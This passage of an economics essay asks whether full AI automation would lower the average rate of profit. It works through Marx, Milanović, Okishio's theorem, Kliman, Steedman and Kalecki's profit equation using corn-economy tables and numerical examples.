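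Milanović thinks the rate of profit may even rise, but a new labour-intensive sector would have to be large to bring that about. Across the whole economy, the rate of profit equals the rate of surplus value multiplied by the share of capital that firms spend on wages. If firms spent half their capital on wages before AI, and the rate of surplus value was 100%, the rate of profit was 50%. To raise it above 50%, the labour-intensive sector in the table would need more than 60% of all capital. If it had 10%, the average rate would be 12.5%.

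In Marx's theory, nurses and teachers produce surplus value only if they work for a firm that profits from their work. Nurses in public hospitals and self-employed cooks add nothing to the pool of surplus value. If half of the labour-intensive sector in the table were public, the remaining firms would make 45 of surplus value on 150 of capital, and the rate of profit would drop to 30%.

The assumption that workers AI can't replace will still hand over half of the value they create is also doubtful. They would be scarce, so they could ask for more. In Jackson and Kanik's model, wages rise in line with the whole economy for workers such as doctors and teachers, who use AI but do not compete with it. If workers in the labour-intensive sector kept four-fifths of the value they create, their wages would total 128 and the sector's surplus value would be 32. The average rate of profit would fall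 to about 15%, and the owners of automated firms would lose most of their gain to workers they don't employ.

Demand for human work may not last either. Milanović's example of this demand is that people would enjoy an AI-generated ice-skater less than an equally beautiful human one. A reader commented under the essay that this taste comes from growing up in a world where people made everything. Children who learn from AI what good music and writing are may not feel that a human performance is worth more.

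### Can a cheaper method lower the rate of profit?

The best-known objection to Marx's claim that the rate of profit tends to fall accepts much of his framework. In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio considered firms that adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices and wages. He proved that if real wages don't change, then once the method has spread and rates of profit are equal again, the new rate can't be lower than the old one. Bowles points out that this rules out new technology as the cause of a falling rate of profit while workers buy the same goods as before, but doesn't disprove the tendency itself.

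The result is easier to see in an economy that produces only corn, which firms use as seed and pay as wages. The harvest is 150 bushels in every column of the table.

| | Old method | New method, same hourly wage | New method, workers keep half the value they create | No workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, in bushels | 50 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Hours of labour | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wages, in bushels | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
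| Profit, in bushels | 50 | 70 | 40 | 75 |
| Rate of profit | 50% | 87.5% | 36% | 100% |
| Hours of labour in a bushel | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Surplus value, in hours | 50 | 17½ | 10 | 0 |

The new method cuts the workforce by four-fifths, and surplus value falls from 50 hours to 17½, as Marx would expect. But the seed and wages now contain far less labour too, so the capital a firm lays out falls proportionally more, from 100 hours to 20. This raises the rate of profit from 50% to 87.5%, and the new rate is the same whether measured in hours or bushels.

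Song's model resembles the third column of figures, where workers keep the same share of the value they create. Because each bushel now takes a quarter as much labour, a constant share means an hour's pay buys four times as much corn. The rate of profit falls to 36% because the wage is higher. If pay less than tripled, the rate would be above the original 50%. Okishio concluded that conflict between employers and workers changes the rate of profit, so the question is again how far wages keep up with productivity.

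The theorem also assumes that labour is the only input firms can't produce. If AI needs sites with cheap electricity and these run short, their owners can charge rent, as the owner of Marx's waterfall did. Everyone else's rate of profit can then fall even if wages stay the same.

### Old machines and falling prices

Okishio's proof covers materials that firms use up within a single period, and later economists extended it to machines that last. Lyu (2025), in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, argues that these extensions changed what counts as a cost by including the normal return on the money tied up in machines. Lyu counts only materials, wages and wear, which is closer to what Marx called the cost price, and finds that a firm can then cut its costs with a method that lowers everyone's rate of profit.

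In one of Lyu's examples, a consumer-goods industry cuts its labour by 35% by installing eight times as much equipment. Firms adopt the method because they save more in wages than they lose to extra wear on the equipment. Once prices have adjusted, the rate of profit across the economy has fallen from 38.7% to 30.0%, although real wages are the same. The economy-wide rate falls here if the method takes more than about 4.5 times the old equipment, but firms would adopt it at up to 15.6 times.

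Few managers would make this choice, because on Lyu's figures the additional equipment returns about 9% a year after wear, while capital earns nearly 39% elsewhere. The example best fits firms that invest because they fear falling behind, which may account for some of the spending on AI data centres. But accepting the lower return reduces an owner's profits whether or not labour is the source of value.

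Kliman (2005), in *The Okishio Theorem*, objects to the proof on different grounds. He argues that it assumes prices are the same when firms buy their materials as when they sell their products. If productivity keeps rising, goods contain less labour each year, so prices measured in labour time fall between purchase and sale. In his example, the return would be 25% a period if prices stayed constant. Prices fall by 8% a period, so the actual return drops from 22% and settles at 15% (1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15), even though real wages stay constant and each new method is cheaper than the last.

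Kliman's calculation describes a real loss, which anyone who bought AI chips shortly before a better model came out has suffered. But the calculation depends on measuring prices in hours of labour. A firm in his example still ends each period with enough to buy 25% more goods than it started with. If money prices hold steady, as central banks try to ensure, its accounts will also show a 25% return. And if the improvements stopped, the rate he calculates would rise to the rate Okishio's method gives.

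### Machines that make machines

In an 1898 essay, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev argued that owners could still make a profit without any human labour, provided the machines produced more than they used up. *Sraffa/von Neumann and falling rate of profit*, a message to a mailing list of Marxist economists, gives a simple example. If 28 computers can make 56 computers in a period without human labour, the rate of profit in making computers is 100%. Competition then brings the same rate to firms that use computers to grow wheat.

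Steedman's *Robots and Capitalism* (1985) worked out a fuller case in reply to Tessa Morris-Suzuki, who had argued that a highly automated economy could keep making profits only as long as people went on designing new software. In his model, firms make software, hardware and a consumer good. At first only software requires labour, its workers receive half of the economy's net output, and the rate of profit is 13.3%. When firms automate software too, surplus value falls to zero, but the rate of profit rises to 31.7% because the owners now receive all of the net output.

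Competition doesn't remove this profit, because even when no person works, making more hardware uses up software and hardware that could have made something else. As long as the economy produces more than it uses up, there is a surplus, and it goes to the owners because there are no workers to claim a share.

Some Marxists accept the numbers but deny that they refute Marx. Arthur (1998), in *Re: Kliman's Draft EEA paper*, wrote that Steedman's figures are fine but show quasi-rents instead of profit. A quasi-rent is income from temporarily scarce equipment, so the label fits this economy poorly, since firms there can make more of every machine in each period. *Re: Sraffa/von Neumann and falling rate of profit*, a reply to the computer example, holds that the labour theory of value does not apply where there is no labour. If so, the example doesn't refute the theory, but the theory also can't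 be used to predict that full automation will bring profit to zero.

On Kliman's method, the computer example has no profit. If the first 28 computers contain 28 hours of past labour and nobody adds any more, the 56 new ones also contain 28 hours in total. Each is worth half as much as before, so the owner has gained nothing in hours, but has twice as many computers. Milanović writes that capitalists will not invest if they expect no profit. That is surely true of money profit, but an owner whose machines double every period has good reason to carry on, even if the gain is not a profit in labour hours.

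### What standard growth models predict

Standard growth models usually assume that machines need people to work with. As owners add machines, each new one has fewer people to work with and earns less, so the rate of profit falls. This result doesn't depend on any theory of value, and it is one reason economists expect a country to grow more slowly once it has built most of what it needs.

Full automation removes that limit. Suppose a machine can do any job that a person can, at the same speed, so that output is

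*Y* = *A*(*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers and *A* what each produces. A machine and a worker both earn *A*, however many machines there are. With one machine per worker, owners receive 50% of the income. With nine they receive 90%, and with 99 they receive 99%. The return on a machine stays the same all the way, so capital's share approaches 100% while the rate of profit does not fall.

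The result is very different if people remain necessary somewhere. If every product needs a few minutes of human work that nothing can replace, those minutes limit output once machines are plentiful, and the people who supply them can claim a growing share of the income. The same scarcity could reduce employers' profits in Milanović's labour-intensive sector. Workers who supply a small amount of irreplaceable work could therefore receive most of the income or very little, depending on whether customers can do without that work.

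The result also depends on what goes into making the AI. Jackson and Kanik assume that workers produce AI without capital, so under competition its makers earn no profit and everything customers pay ends up as wages, mostly for engineers and researchers. In the real industry, most of the money goes to chips, buildings and electricity. Owners would receive nearly all the income only if machines could also make the chips and put up the buildings, and people still do much of that work.

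### Who would buy the goods?

Milanović argues that standard economics also leads to zero profit, but for a different reason. If production needs no workers, nobody earns a wage, and it is unclear who would buy the output. In his view, only a growing labour-intensive sector or massive redistribution to people without work can prevent this.

Another reader of his essay answered with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. Leave out government and foreign trade, and assume that workers spend all their wages. The wages that firms pay then come back to them as sales, so total profit, before allowing for wear on equipment, is

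profit = owners' consumption + investment

In a hypothetical economy, firms sell 100 of goods in a year and pay 60 in wages. Owners spend 15 on themselves and 25 on new equipment, so profit is 40. If firms then automate everything, they lose the 60 of sales to workers but save 60 in wages. Profit is still 40 if the owners go on spending 40.

So profit does not have to vanish with wages, but more than half of what firms could produce now has no buyer. Factories may stand idle. Alternatively, prices may fall by 60%, in which case the 40 that owners spend buys everything the economy can make. Owners would then be far richer, and people without property would have nothing to spend. Owners may also become nervous and cut their spending to 20, in which case total profit falls to 20 as well. Milanović's fear is reasonable as a warning about a slump, but it doesn't establish that profit must end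 near zero.

By the same arithmetic, redistribution would cost owners less than they might expect. If the government taxes them 30 and gives the money to people without work, who spend it, sales rise from 40 to 70. Profit is 70 before the tax and 40 after it, which is what owners would have earned without the tax. The additional goods come from factories that would otherwise stand idle. An individual owner would still rather not pay, because most of the money is spent at other firms.

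Investment can also sustain demand, even when machines are built only to make more machines. Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary and economist, ridiculed economists who thought that production could create its own market in this way. She asked, in effect, what the expansion was for if each year's machines served only to expand production in the next. In Kalecki's equation, investment supports profit whatever its purpose, because a new data centre is a sale for its builder, but the spending has to continue.

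Heavy investment can also pull down the rate of profit with no change in the amount of labour. If owners invest a fraction *i* of their profit, their capital grows at the rate *g* = *ir*, so

*r* = *g*/*i*

If capital grows by 5% a year and owners invest half their profit, the rate of profit is 10%. If they invest all of it and capital still grows by 5%, the rate is only 5%. Milanović's reader thinks that investing a rising share of profit is enough to make the rate fall.

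AI spending was probably raising total profit in 2026 because sellers recorded the revenue before buyers recorded most of the cost. When a technology company buys chips, the chipmaker counts the sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over five or six years. The same was true of much of what the largest technology companies spent on data centres. If the spending slows, suppliers' sales will fall while buyers are still recording the cost of earlier purchases.

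### What would settle it

The test of whether profit depends on human labour has to be the average rate of profit on all capital, across all industries. One profitable factory without workers would not settle the question, since a Marxist can trace its profit to workers elsewhere. Even a single country may be too small, as a heavily automated America could earn its profits from the labour of people abroad. A fall in labour's share of income would not settle it either, because relative surplus value and standard growth models both predict one.

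Song's prediction would gain support if the hours people work and the average rate of profit both fell for many years, while real wages stood still and there was no slump. The real wage matters because under Okishio's theorem the rate of profit can fall when pay rises fast enough. If hours fell sharply and the rate of profit held steady, Song's version of the theory would be wrong. Milanović's version would need the rate to hold steady where firms were hiring many carers, cooks and teachers, and to fall where they weren't.

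The evidence so far supports Okishio. Li, Gu and Liang studied American non-financial corporations from 1947 to 2018, when spending on equipment rose steadily relative to wages. After allowing for the real wage, they found that this rise went with a higher rate of profit in the long run. The economist Anwar Shaikh had questioned whether firms choose their methods as Okishio assumed, but this result suggests that the theorem describes their behaviour well enough. However, firms still employed people for most tasks throughout this period, so the study can't show what happens to profit when they employ hardly anyone.

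The 18.7% rise in profit per unit of output that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for non-financial corporations in 2026 also points towards a higher rate of profit. The rate of profit also depends on how much capital the firms used, but that capital would have had to grow about as fast as their profit to stop the rate from rising. That is unlikely in so short a time, even with the data-centre boom.

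This is only weak evidence against Song, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. The AI developers' losses are not evidence for Song either. These firms employ few people relative to the computing they buy, as Song's model assumes, but they may be losing money mainly because each new AI model costs so much to train.
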